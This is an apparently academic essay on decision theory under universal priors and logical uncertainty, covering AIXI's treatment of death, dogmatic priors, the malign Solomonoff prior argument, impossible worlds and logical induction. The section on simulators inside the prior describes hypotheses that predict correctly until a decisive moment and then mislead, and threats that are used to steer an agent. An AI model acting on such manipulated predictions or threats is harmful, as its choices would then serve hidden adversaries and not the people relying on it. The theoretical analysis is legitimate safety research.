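Here ν(x) is the original weight of the string x. The probability of ending exactly at x is ν(x) minus the sum of the weights of its one-symbol continuations. On the three-program machine, the history "0, and then nothing" has probability 1/2.

The universal prior is therefore a proper distribution if histories that end count as worlds. The agent then needs a utility for each of them. Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment is a good test of how much these utilities matter. At each step the agent chooses action 1, which gives a reward of 1, or action 2, which gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. A reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Always choosing action 2 gives a reward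 at step t with probability 2⁻ᵗ, so it is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, which is less than the safe policy.

This calculation counts only the rewards received before a history ends. If every step after the end instead counts as a reward of c, the risky policy is worth 2/3 × (1 + c), while the safe policy is still worth 1.

| Value of each missed step (c) | Risky policy | Better policy |
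|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | Safe |
| 0 | 2/3 | Safe |
| 1/2 | 1 | Neither |
| 1 | 4/3 | Risky |

The universal prior does not determine c, and c can even change by accident. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves that an agent like AIXI treats missing weight exactly as it would a state that pays 0 forever. Adding a constant to every reward normally makes no difference to an agent's choices, but here it can, because the 0 for missing weight does not shift with the rewards. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0. If we subtract 3 from both payments in the perilous environment, the safe policy is worth −2 and the risky one −1/3, so the agent now prefers the risk.

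Experience doesn't correct the agent's estimate of the danger. Each time the agent survives a one-half chance of death, the hypothesis that describes the danger loses half its weight relative to a version of the same environment without the danger. After ten such steps, the safe version's relative weight has grown by a factor of 1,024. Only the agent's death could be evidence the other way, and the agent can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI eventually becomes sure it will survive the actions it takes, whatever the true risk. If it has never jumped off a cliff, it may still believe that jumping would kill it.

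If missing weight represents ignorance, there is no single distribution to use. Wyeth and Hutter replace it with a credal set, which is a collection of probability distributions that the agent does not choose between. The set contains every distribution that gives each event at least the weight ν gives it, so its members differ in how they share out the missing weight among the possible continuations. To evaluate a policy they use the Choquet integral, a way of averaging that still works when weights don't add up. For utilities that are never negative, it is

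∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, taken over all utility levels b from 0 upwards.

At each level b, the integral takes the weight of the infinite histories worth at least b. An unfinished history counts towards this weight only if all its continuations are worth at least b, so it has the value of its worst continuation. The integral therefore equals the lowest expected utility in the credal set. On the three-program machine, A's weight would go to the continuation 01, and the bet would be worth 1/4 − 2/4 − 2/2 = −5/4.

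The pessimistic rule gives the same values as AIXI's usual formula when rewards are never negative and can be 0, because the worst continuation then has zero reward. In the perilous environment, however, the smallest possible reward is 1. The risky policy is then worth 4/3 by Wyeth and Hutter's definitions and beats the safe one, because under the pessimistic rule rewards continue after the hypothesis stops producing output.

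The ignorance interpretation has a computational advantage. If the utility function is continuous and never negative, and programs can approximate both it and the weights from below, then a program can also approximate from below the Choquet value of a policy and the value of the best policy. The death interpretation doesn't guarantee this when rewards can be negative, because an ended history may then be better than its worst continuation. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that the benefit is modest, since existing methods for approximating AIXI need only a weaker kind of computability. They also know of no strong argument that missing weight tends to match a real chance of death, and they accept that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. This leaves open the number that matters most to an agent choosing between the two policies.

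### A change of machine

The choice of universal machine affects every weight. In prediction, data eventually outweigh this effect, but an updateless agent keeps its original weights. If its choice matters only in worlds that produce the observations it has seen, the other worlds cancel out of the comparison, and data reduce the machine's influence as they do in prediction. But in a puzzle like counterfactual mugging, the agent's choice after seeing heads also matters in the world where the coin landed tails. Paying costs $100 in the heads world, and being willing to pay earns $10,000 in the tails world, so the agent should pay if the tails world has more than a hundredth of the heads world's weight. If the programs for the two worlds have equal lengths, it should pay. On a machine where the tails program is 7 bits longer, the ratio is 1/128, so it should refuse, and no later observation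 can settle which machine was right.

Agents that do update have a similar problem, because their actions determine what they learn. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how severe the problem can be by constructing two priors that each meet the formal definition of a universal prior.

The first makes an agent indifferent between all policies. Suppose the agent cares only about its first m steps and has two possible actions, 0 and 1. The machine reads m random bits at the start of each program, which determine whether it swaps the agent's action at each step before passing it to the environment. Every program in which action 0 leads to a prize is therefore matched by an equally long program in which action 1 leads to the same prize, so all policies have the same expected reward. Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural because it has no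 programs of m bits or fewer.

The second construction, the dogmatic prior, can make an agent follow almost any computable policy. It gives half its weight to an environment that behaves like the ordinary universal mixture while the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. The ordinary mixture gets a weight of ε/2, for some small ε. While the agent follows the policy, the two make identical predictions, so no evidence can change their relative weights, and the ordinary mixture's share stays at ε/(1 + ε). With rewards limited to between 0 and 1, departing from the policy can be worth at most that much. If ε is 0.01, the agent will follow the policy whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

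In one example, the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly. An agent with this prior would keep following the policy and get an average reward of 1/3, although guessing at random would average 1/2. An agent that cares only about its next reward avoids this problem, because later punishment for deviating can't deter it.

The machine with the dogmatic prior needs only about 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one when ε is 0.01. In Solomonoff's theorem, 7 bits add about 2.4 to the upper bound on the total squared error over an infinite future. The same 7-bit difference can determine everything the agent ever does, because the agent learns to predict the results of the actions it takes but not of those it avoids.

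Leike and Hutter also examine a score for whole policies, calculated before any data arrive. A policy's score is the sum of its expected rewards in all environments, each multiplied by the environment's prior weight, so it has the same form as the updateless sum. They prove that an agent that is optimal on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another. Any computable policy, including "do nothing", scores close to the maximum on some machine. Universality alone therefore barely limits which policy an updateless agent should choose.

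We could allow only natural machines. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to define them by how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the distribution he sought doesn't exist. We could instead allow only machines that can imitate a reference machine, and be imitated by it, with few extra bits, but we would then have to choose the reference machine.

Another option is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that Thompson sampling reduces the problem. With this method, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current weight and acts for a while as if it were true. Exploration helps an agent that has time to learn from its mistakes and can survive them, but Leike and Hutter point out that one exploration method requires experiments that the agent expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Exploration also doesn't help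 with a single choice, or with a sum whose weights never change.

### Worlds no program generates

The universal prior also leaves out every world that no program can generate, such as one where Dai's trustworthy aliens really have a device that can determine whether any given program will halt.

Despite this exclusion, the agent can still take any finite record of the device's answers seriously. Suppose the device has answered correctly for the first million programs. Anyone who knows how many of the million halt can run them all side by side until that many have stopped, and conclude that the rest never will. A short program with a 20-bit number written into it can therefore print all million answers, and the universal prior gives them a weight of roughly one in a million, times a constant. But the number needs more bits as the list grows, and the weight of the first n answers falls to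 zero as n increases, so the agent gives no weight to the claim that the device is right about every program. If its utility function is continuous, as Wyeth and Hutter require, what happens after a long enough time hardly affects its choices, and it loses little by excluding that claim, whereas an agent that cared about the claim itself would lose everything it cared about.

A prior built on machines that already contain such a device would give the aliens' report some weight. But the aliens could then report a stronger device, one that decides whether programs using the first device will halt. Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, argues that this regress never ends. For any probability distribution P over the whole numbers, there is a smallest number to which P assigns a probability below 1/3^^^3. That phrase and the definition of P together form a short description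 of the number. If short descriptions deserve substantial weight, P gives this number far too little. The argument resembles Berry's paradox, which concerns the smallest number that cannot be defined in a given number of words.

Demski replied that description length might not be the only thing that should determine probability. He also doubted that the number is well defined, because it seems to refer to every level of the Tarski hierarchy, a series of languages that can each define truth for the one below. Dai answered that for any particular P, the number belongs at most one level above P. He then gave a version of the argument that doesn't mention length. For each n, let xₙ be the first object to which P gives a probability less than 1/3^^^n. A rival distribution P′ gives xₙ a probability of 1/3ⁿ and reduces P's other probabilities to compensate. At n = 2, P gives the object less than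 one part in 7.6 trillion and P′ gives it 1/9, which is more than 847 billion times as much. This factor grows without limit as n increases, so P cannot dominate P′.

The proof of Hutter's theorem about computable weightings uses a similar construction. It divides the whole numbers into blocks, with 2ⁿ⁻¹ numbers in the nth block, and finds the number in each block to which a weighting P gives the least weight. That weight is at most the block's average, which is at most 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. A rival weighting Q gives the same number a weight of 1/(n(n + 1)). In the 20th block, P gives the number at most 1/524,288 and Q gives it 1/420. If a program can compute P, another can compute Q, so no computable weighting dominates all the others.

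This proof doesn't apply to the universal prior, because no program can compute the prior's values and find the least likely number in each block. But Hutter shows that the proof still works when every program involved can use a device that solves the halting problem. So a prior can cover more worlds with stronger devices, but no proper distribution ever dominates everything definable at its own level. Including every world that has a mathematical description would also include inconsistent theories, which Demski's logical prior had to filter out.

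Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave Dai a different reply. He thought the universal prior was meant to do almost as well as any computable way of reasoning about the universe, and was never meant to assume that the universe itself is computable. A person who theorises about uncomputable physics is still, as far as we know, a computable reasoner. Dai agreed that such a person could not beat the universal prior at prediction.

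He then found a betting game where the person could do better. The sequence contains BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, then BB(4) ones and a zero, and so on, where BB is the busy beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function. In each round a player bets on 0, which pays 1 if the next symbol is a zero, or on 1, which always pays 2⁻¹⁰⁰. After the first few rounds, a person should always bet on 1, because the payments add up to far more than 1 before the next zero arrives. The universal prior assigns a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to a zero at any position with a short enough description, such as twice the length of the last run. An agent using it keeps betting on 0 at those positions, and its losses relative to the person grow without limit.

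The person in this game only has to prove that one strategy pays more than the other, and never calculates an expected utility. A computable reasoner can prove this even when the probabilities are uncomputable. The game is a counterexample to the idea that near-optimal prediction guarantees near-optimal choices. However, it relies on adding up payments forever without discounting, so a bounded utility function would limit the loss.

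The result also weakens Dai's later argument that a finite brain can't distribute its care too differently from some universal prior. A brain can hold the definition of P′ without being able to calculate P′, so someone could decide to care about worlds in proportion to P′ even though no program can compute those weights. The argument from dominance applies only to people whose weights a program can compute.

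### Simulators inside the prior

Worlds that programs generate may contain agents who want to influence whoever uses the prior. Paul Christiano made this argument in a 2016 blog post, according to *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, whose author has never found it convincing.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* starts from the fact that a very short program can run a universe with simple laws. It argues that some of these universes will produce intelligent beings, who will gradually control more of their surroundings. The program must also specify which part of the universe to print, such as one cell of a grid read at regular intervals. The inhabitants can work out which places are easiest to specify and write whatever they like there. They might exactly copy the observations of a decision-maker in another universe up to an important choice, then continue the string in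 a way that serves their own purposes. Until that point the program predicts everything correctly, so it loses no weight.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* calls the simulators' universe Adversaria and the decision-maker's universe Predictoria. It quotes Dai's estimate that a program for a simulated Predictoria need not be much longer than one for the real Predictoria. Both programs contain laws of physics, starting conditions and a pointer to the right place. If Adversaria runs a trillion simulations, and each has about as much weight as the real Predictoria, the simulations dominate the predictions. *Probabilities are not the right concept* similarly estimates that even a one-in-a-billion chance that some civilisation uses a billionth of its resources on such simulations would be enough for them to vastly outnumber the real cases.

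Counting copies is a little misleading here because the simulations, like observer-moments in UDASSA, have to share the weight of the world that contains them. A trillion of them can therefore never outweigh Adversaria itself. If it takes 40 extra bits to specify one of the trillion simulations, the advantage of having so many disappears. The simulators do benefit from copying only decision-makers. A program that runs ordinary physics has to specify that the observations come from a camera or a brain rather than a dust cloud or the inside of a star, but Adversaria's inhabitants have already done most of that selecting.

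The same essay lists many conditions for the simulators to succeed. Adversaria must be simple, produce life fairly early, have plenty of computing power, and contain beings who care about influencing other universes. The simulators may have to coordinate with rivals. They also can't calculate the universal prior, so it is hard for them to predict someone who uses it. And each time a predicted interference fails to happen, the programs that predicted it are ruled out. The essay concludes that the argument isn't obviously flawed but that the prior is probably not malign in practice. That seems fair, since nobody has estimated the lengths of the competing programs.

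Solomonoff's limit on total error doesn't remove the danger, because it doesn't restrict when the errors occur. Someone in the discussion of the essay pointed out that a hypothesis with goals of its own could predict correctly until the moment that mattered most, then make a false prediction.

Simulators can also influence an expected-utility sum by raising the stakes. Suppose an action is worth 10 in ordinary worlds, which have nine-tenths of the weight. In the remaining tenth, simulators respond to the action with something worth −100. The action's expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the simulators can stop the agent from taking it even though the agent thinks they probably don't exist. Bounding utility only partly limits this influence. If no outcome can be worse than −100, simulators with a tenth of the weight can still block any action whose ordinary value is below about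 11.

One commenter suggested that a better decision theory would solve this. Simulators gain nothing by threatening an agent whose policy is to ignore threats, so they would have no reason to simulate it. In an updateless sum, that policy would then avoid the −100. Another commenter objected that the agent needs a prior to work out what situation it is in, and that manipulated beliefs look to the agent like ordinary facts about what will happen next. An agent that can't tell threats from ordinary facts can't ignore only the threats.

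## Whether credences over impossible worlds can be coherent

Fallenstein and Cozic give impossible worlds weights that add up to 1, which is easy to do. But an agent bets on sentences, and its credence, or degree of belief, in a sentence is the total weight of the worlds where that sentence is true. These credences can break the simplest rules of logic even when the weights add up correctly.

### A conjunction likelier than one of its parts

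Consider three sentences about the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi: "it is odd", "it is greater than 4", and "it is odd and greater than 4". An agent could divide its weight among four worlds as follows. The last column gives the result of a trade with a bookmaker.

| Sentences true in the world | Weight | Result of the trade |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.1 | −$0.30 |
| "Odd and greater than 4" and "odd" | 0.2 | −$0.30 |
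| Only "odd and greater than 4" | 0.3 | +$0.70 |
| None of them | 0.4 | −$0.30 |

The weights add up to 1, but the agent's credence is 0.6 in "odd and greater than 4" and only 0.3 in "odd". It will therefore buy a ticket for 60 cents that is worth $1 if the digit is odd and greater than 4, and sell a ticket for 30 cents that is worth $1 if the digit is odd. The trade is fair by the agent's weights (0.3 × 0.70 − 0.7 × 0.30 = 0) only because it gains 70 cents in the third world, where the digit is odd and greater than 4 without being odd. In reality, the agent is certain to lose $1.30 if the digit is 1 or 3 and 30 cents otherwise.

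Elliott (2017), in *Impossible worlds and partial belief*, gives a recipe for examples like this. The sentences are ranked from most to least believed. One world makes all of them true and has a weight equal to the lowest credence. The next makes all but the least believed sentence true and has a weight equal to the gap between the two lowest credences, and so on up the list. A world where none of the sentences is true gets the remaining weight. This recipe reproduces any credences, however foolish. But Elliott notes that if every world must make at least one of a sentence and its negation true, the credences in the two must add up to at least 1.

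Halpern and Pucella prove that, in their logic of knowledge and probability, the only general rule for the probability of a sentence is that it lies between 0 and 1. Two other rules connect probability with knowledge: any sentence the agent knows must have a probability above 0, and whatever the agent knows about its own probabilities must be correct. Under the awareness approach, by contrast, an agent may not know that two sentences are equivalent, but they still have equal probabilities, and the probabilities of a sentence and its negation still add up to 1. Halpern and Pucella think impossible worlds are the more natural way to model probabilistic reasoning with limited resources. But impossible worlds permit any price for the ticket on pi, which is a drawback for a bettor who wants advice.

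### Obvious contradictions and subtle ones

The natural remedy is to give weight to subtle impossibilities, such as a wrong digit far out in pi, but not to obvious ones, such as a true conjunction with a false part. The philosopher David Lewis wanted a distinction like this, but wrote in a letter that although he could reason about subtly impossible situations, he did not understand how they differed from blatantly impossible ones. Bjerring's *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* proves that this distinction cannot be maintained for complete worlds, in which every sentence or its negation is true.

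Bjerring calls a set of sentences blatantly inconsistent if a contradiction follows in at most one step of inference. The sentences A, B, "if A then (if B then C)" and "not C" are only subtly inconsistent, because reaching a contradiction from them takes two steps. But a complete world where all four are true must also make "if B then C" either true or false, and it is blatantly impossible in both cases. If that sentence is true, it gives C in one step from B, which contradicts "not C". If it is false, A and "if A then (if B then C)" give "if B then C" in one step, which contradicts its being false.

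A complete impossible world contains an obvious error even when the calculation it contradicts is long. Suppose a calculation leads from the axioms of arithmetic to "the digit is a 3", and each line follows from earlier ones in a single step. Take a complete world where the axioms are true and the digit is a 7. The last line is false there, so some line must be the first false one. The lines it depends on are all true, so anyone could refute the error in one step.

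Bjerring's proof doesn't depend on a particular calculation. Suppose a complete world obeys two rules everywhere: exactly one of each sentence and its negation is true, and "if A then B" is false exactly when A is true and B is false. The truth values of the simplest sentences then determine all the others, as in a truth table, so the world is consistent. An inconsistent complete world must therefore break a rule somewhere, and every such break is a blatant contradiction. If we remove the blatantly impossible worlds, no impossible worlds remain, and the agent knows every truth of propositional logic (the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if"). If we keep them, the model again fits agents that can't make even the simplest inference. Bjerring expects similar results for stronger logics.

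Whether this defeats the remedy depends on what we expect an agent to notice. The error in a world with the wrong digit may be easy to see once someone points to it, but it could be on line 400 billion of the calculation, and finding it could take as long as calculating the digit. An agent can reasonably give weight to a world with a blatant contradiction it hasn't found, and Fallenstein's construction allows this.

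Bjerring leaves open the use of partial worlds, in which some sentences are neither true nor false. Gaifman's reasoner, who considers only a finite set of sentences, has worlds of this kind. If line 400 billion is not in the set, no world has to contain the error. But a world can leave out too much. If "A and B" is the only sentence with a truth value in a world, and it is true, a competent agent should be able to add A. Suppose we then exclude every world that leaves out something that follows in one step from what is true in it. Each remaining world also contains everything that follows in two steps, or three, or a trillion, so the agent is logically omniscient again. Partial worlds help only if the agent may leave some easy inferences undone, and Bjerring gives no rule for deciding which.

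### Propositions that no sentence expresses

Elliott objects to weights on impossible worlds for a different reason. In probability theory, a proposition is a set of worlds. An agent who has probabilities for two sets normally also has one for the complement of each (all the other worlds) and one for the overlap of the two sets. When all the worlds are possible, sentences describe these sets. For example, the worlds where "roses are red" isn't true are exactly the worlds where "roses are not red" is true.

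If anything can happen in a world, "roses are not red" no longer describes the complement of the set of worlds where roses are red, because roses are both red and not red in some worlds, and perhaps neither in others. No other sentence describes the complement either, because for any two sentences there is a world where both are true. An agent that is 70% confident that roses are red is therefore 30% confident in something that no sentence expresses. The set of worlds where "roses are red" and "violets are blue" are both true has the same problem, since their conjunction may be false in some of those worlds. Elliott concludes that the agent has at least as many attitudes towards inexpressible propositions as towards expressible ones.

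We could restore the match by requiring that exactly one of a sentence and its negation is true in each world, and that a conjunction is true exactly when both its parts are. Elliott argues that any other way of restoring it would be arbitrary, as long as there are enough worlds to represent ordinary consistent beliefs. But these requirements give an unrealistic picture of limited reasoning. "Not" and "and" are enough to express all of propositional logic, so the agent would never make a mistake in an argument that used only those two words, however long it was. Yet if "or" is a separate basic word in the language, the same agent might fail to infer "roses are red or violets are blue" from "roses are red".

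A defender of impossible worlds could reply that some thoughts can't be put into words. Elliott accepts that this may be true in rare cases, perhaps involving private experience, but finds it hard to believe of most thoughts about roses. Another reply treats the extra 30% as the degree to which the agent rejects "roses are red". That may work for complements, but it doesn't explain the probabilities of overlaps.

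A third reply is to stop requiring probabilities for complements and overlaps. Elliott objects that the weights would then be only a complicated way of listing the agent's credences, and that the standard theorems for inferring probabilities from preferences would no longer apply. He would rather keep ordinary probability and accept its strict demands, since people may be less incoherent than they seem.

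The third reply is more attractive for an expected-utility sum than Elliott's discussion suggests. The sum needs a weight and a utility for each world, not an attitude towards every set of worlds. Some of the sets are also useful in betting even if no sentence describes them. For example, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's tickets with two winning conditions pay in every world where at least one of two sentences is true, whether or not the sentence that joins them with "or" is true there.

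### Why no program can be coherent about arithmetic

We could instead exclude impossible worlds and require fully coherent credences. Every theorem of Peano arithmetic would then have probability 1. If arithmetic proves that two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true would have to equal the sum of their probabilities. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no program can compute such probabilities to whatever accuracy we choose.

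Suppose a program could compute these probabilities to any desired accuracy. We could then use it to build a theory one sentence at a time. The probabilities of the first sentence and its negation add up to 1, so at least one of them is above zero. We compute both more and more accurately until we find one that is certainly above zero, and add it to the theory. Next we compare our first choice combined with the second sentence and our first choice combined with the second sentence's negation. The probabilities of these two combinations add up to the probability of the first choice, so again at least one is above zero, and we can find it the same way and continue.

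The theory never conflicts with arithmetic, because any combination of sentences that arithmetic refutes has probability zero. For every sentence, the theory eventually includes either that sentence or its negation. A program could therefore decide every sentence of a complete and consistent theory that contains arithmetic, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

A program also cannot approximate coherent credences from below, as it can the universal prior, because the probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to 1, so lower bounds that converge to them would let the program compute both. It can still approximate coherent credences as it can Demski's prior, with estimates that may rise and fall before they settle. Mercier and colleagues construct coherent probabilities of this kind. Their method goes through the sentences in order, adds each one unless the theory so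 far refutes it, and then mixes several theories built this way. They consider the result useless to finite reasoners because there is never a guarantee of how close an estimate is to its final value.

The problem gets worse if we add another natural requirement, that the probability of "every number has this property" be the limit of the probabilities that the first n numbers have it. Mercier and colleagues show that this removes all uncertainty about arithmetic. Take a property that a calculation can check, and the claim that some number has it. If the claim is true, arithmetic proves it, so it has probability 1. If it is false, arithmetic refutes each case in turn, and the new requirement gives the claim probability 0. The same reasoning then settles claims of the form "some number is such that every number…", and so on through all of arithmetic. The claims with probability 1 are then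 exactly the truths of arithmetic, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define that set.

Mercier and colleagues suggest impossible worlds as a next step. They propose that an agent need not know every theorem, but that once it has learned A and "if A then B", it should be certain of B. However, if the agent is certain of all the axioms from the start and the rule applies to every pair of sentences at once, the problem of long proofs returns. To avoid it, the agent has to learn the theorems over time.

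### A market in sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program whose credences improve from day to day and become coherent only in the limit. The paper treats a credence as a market price. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a credence of 50%. A slow theorem-prover publishes a growing list of theorems. On day n, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

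A trader is a method that produces, for each day n, a plan for how many shares to buy or sell at each possible set of prices. It must produce the plan in time polynomial in n. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader can exploit them to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion.

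Garrabrant and colleagues use impossible worlds to value a trader's shares before any proof settles them. They define a world as any assignment of true or false to every sentence. On day n, they value the shares in each world that obeys propositional logic and makes all the theorems published so far true. Such a world can have the wrong digit of pi until the published theorems rule it out. This method excludes worlds that violate propositional logic but allows some that violate only arithmetic, so Bjerring's theorem does not remove the worlds that violate only arithmetic.

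*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains why the method uses worlds instead of waiting for proofs. If a share paid out only when someone proved the sentence, its price would measure whether the sentence is provable. A sentence that arithmetic can neither prove nor refute would then have a price of zero, as would its negation. With worlds, both prices can be above zero and add up to $1.

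The criterion corrects the agent at the start of this section, which priced "odd and greater than 4" at 60 cents and "odd" at 30 cents. A trader can buy shares of the cheaper sentence and sell the same number of shares of the more expensive one, setting that number equal to the price gap in dollars. The trader then buys 0.3 shares of "odd" for 9 cents and sells 0.3 shares of "odd and greater than 4" for 18 cents. In every world that obeys propositional logic, the shares it bought pay at least as much as the shares it sold, so it gains at least 9 cents. In general, a gap of g dollars earns the trader at least g² dollars each day it occurs. The total profit can stay finite only if gaps of 10 cents or more occur on finitely many days.

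Traders' plans must respond continuously to prices, so a tiny change in price can't cause a jump in an order. Garrabrant and colleagues need this because some sentences refer to the market itself. For example, the sentence "my price is below 50 cents" is true and worth buying if its price is below 50 cents, and false and worth selling otherwise. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would buy or sell at every price. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. The algorithm looks for prices at which a single combined trader has nothing to gain, and adds more of the possible traders to the combination each day.

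From this one criterion, Garrabrant and colleagues derive many of the properties people had wanted. In the limit, every theorem costs $1, every refutable sentence costs nothing, and no sentence costs more than something it implies. The prices also reflect statistical patterns. If no fast method can predict the far digits of pi, the price on day n of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. A trader who kept buying such shares at 5 cents would gain about 5 cents on each, on average, so the price can't stay that low. The bettor's 10% now follows from a general principle rather than a convenient choice of prior.

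### How the market relates to the universal prior

The limiting prices also strictly dominate Solomonoff's universal prior M. To compare the two, suppose we add an endless series of new symbols that no axiom mentions, and let each stand for one bit of an unknown string. For some fixed fraction c > 0, the limiting price of "the string begins with x" is at least c·M(x) for every x, but no fixed fraction works in the other direction. One difference is that M gives a total weight of zero to the strings that encode complete, consistent extensions of arithmetic, while a logical inductor gives them positive weight.

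Description length still matters for sentences that the axioms don't refute. If the shortest program that prints such a sentence has k bits, the sentence's limiting price is at least a constant times 2⁻ᵏ. A refutable sentence has a limiting price of zero, however short it is. The 10% for pi comes from the pattern in the digits, not from program length.

Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to get an expected value from the prices. For a utility between 0 and 1, they divide that range into n equal steps and average the prices of "the utility is above 0", "the utility is above 1/n" and so on. With four steps and prices of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, the expected utility is 0.5. Like the digit-by-digit method, this method can't give a value above 1, even if the prices are badly incoherent.

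### What the prices leave open

The guarantees concern the long run and allow almost any price on a particular day. If we change a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, it remains a logical inductor. Its price for "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit is a 7" could be 90 cents for the first trillion days, which would make the $1 bet worth 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 1 = 9.8. It could also be 5 cents, in which case the agent should decline the bet. The theorem about the digits of pi doesn't help, because it describes how the price of the nth digit on day n behaves as n grows, and doesn't constrain the price of any particular digit today.

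There also can't be a general method for telling how close the prices are to their limits. If a program could calculate the remaining error for every sentence, it could compute coherent probabilities over arithmetic, which Mercier and colleagues prove is impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the known bounds on convergence are poor and that their algorithm is impractical.

Any two logical inductors for the same axioms must eventually agree about everything those axioms prove or refute, but they can disagree forever about sentences the axioms leave open. Their prices may depend on which traders enter first and how much money each has, just as the universal prior depends on the choice of machine. If the axioms can't prove a true general law about numbers, a logical inductor may check it for one number after another without ever becoming certain of it. Garrabrant and colleagues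 point out that no computable method can avoid this while also being coherent in the limit.

Researchers still use logical induction to model reasoning before a proof is available. *Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses programs that cooperate with an opponent only if they can prove that the opponent will cooperate. Such a program either finds a proof within its time limit or doesn't, and cannot represent a strong suspicion. A logical inductor could assign a probability to "the opponent cooperates" and revise it as the search continues.

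Savage's bettor would still have to decide how long to search because, as Garrabrant and colleagues say, the algorithm does not "think about what to think about". It cannot concentrate on the one digit that matters to the bettor, or stop once further calculation would cost more than the bet is worth.

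## What impossible worlds are worth, and whether proofs remove their weight

To value a bet on a far digit of pi, a bettor needs both a credence in each sentence about pi and a utility for the world where the digit is a 7, even if it is really a 3. In classical logic that world has no definite utility, because a contradiction implies every statement.

Suppose that "the digit is a 7" is both true and false. Since it is true, so is "the digit is a 7 or the bet pays a billion dollars." But "the digit is a 7" is also false, so the bet must pay a billion dollars. The same steps show that the bet pays nothing. Logicians call this explosion. *Generalized explosion principles* (2023) defines a principle of explosion broadly, as a rule by which some set of sentences implies every sentence in the language. *The Inference Framework* (2022) accordingly makes every proposition true in any world that contains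 a contradiction.

If the bettor's worlds had to include all their consequences, the nine wrong digits would all give the same world, in which every ticket both wins and loses.

### Reading the utility from one sentence

In an impossible world, the consequences of true sentences need not be true. Halpern and Pucella define such a world by listing exactly the sentences that are true in it. Fallenstein's algorithm uses similar lists and takes a world's utility from the one sentence that gives the utility program's output. A list for the bet might include "the digit is a 7", "the agent accepts" and "the program returns 11". The agent assigns this world a utility of 11 and ignores whatever else would follow from the list.

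A different list might combine the 7 with "the program returns −1". Fallenstein's filter deletes that list once it has found the theorem that accepting the bet returns 11 if the digit is a 7. This theorem depends only on the rules of the bet, so a search should find it long before it finds the digit. If the ten digits are equally likely and nothing else distinguishes the lists, the value of accepting changes as follows:

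| What the search has found | Value of accepting |
|---|---|
| The program returns either 11 or −1 | 5 |
| It returns 11 if the digit is a 7, and −1 otherwise | 0.2 |
| The digit itself | 11 or −1 |

The value is sensible only in the middle row, where the search has connected the digit to the payout but has not yet calculated the digit. Before it makes that connection, the utilities are arbitrary.

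Without a program proved to return a single number, an agent that valued happy people might face a list containing both "there are a million happy people" and "there are two million", and have no rule for choosing between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Mark Jago's more general worry that worlds with no logical structure do no better than an arbitrary set of sentences. In the bet, all the useful structure comes from the theorems in the filter.

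### Logics in which contradictions do not spread

Another approach is to change the logic. In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction does not imply everything. Nicholas Rescher and Robert Brandom, for example, built inconsistent worlds by superposing consistent ones, so that whatever is true in either original is true in the result. If we superpose a world where the bookmaker pays and a world where the bookmaker refuses, "the bookmaker pays" and "the bookmaker does not pay" are both true, but their conjunction is not, so nothing follows about a billion dollars.

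This construction cannot produce the world the bettor needs. If the digit is a 3, no possible world has a 7 in that place, so no superposition of possible worlds does either.

Other paraconsistent logics do allow a world where the digit is both a 7 and a 3. The rules of the bet then give both 11 and −1 as results. If this world has a weight of 0.1, and the bet loses in all the others, accepting is worth anything from −1 to 0.2, depending on which result we count. Using such a logic removes the billion dollars, but the bettor still doesn't know whether to accept.

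Ordinary arithmetic makes the problem worse. If the digit is both 7 and 3, then 7 = 3. Subtracting 3 from both sides gives 4 = 0, and multiplying by 3 gives 12 = 0, so a twelve-dollar payout equals no payout. This argument doesn't use the rule that a contradiction implies everything. *Generalized explosion principles* points out that there are several such rules, that a logic can block one and keep another, and that one of them uses a constant for falsity instead of negation. In arithmetic, "0 = 1" plays a similar role, since it makes every number equal to 0.

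Timothy Williamson has used a similar chain of inferences to argue against reasoning from impossible suppositions. If 5 + 7 were 13, he argues, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and so on down to 0 = 1. It would follow that if I had given no answers to a question, I would have given one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno reply that this conclusion sounds false only because we have stopped supposing that 0 = 1. Their reply may answer Williamson's objection, but it doesn't help the bettor, who has to keep supposing that 0 = 1 to work out what the ticket pays.

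Even if we weakened the arithmetic as well as the logic, the agent would still have to believe every consequence of the weaker system. A limited agent can't do that, just as it can't follow all of classical logic.

### Taking the result with the shorter proof

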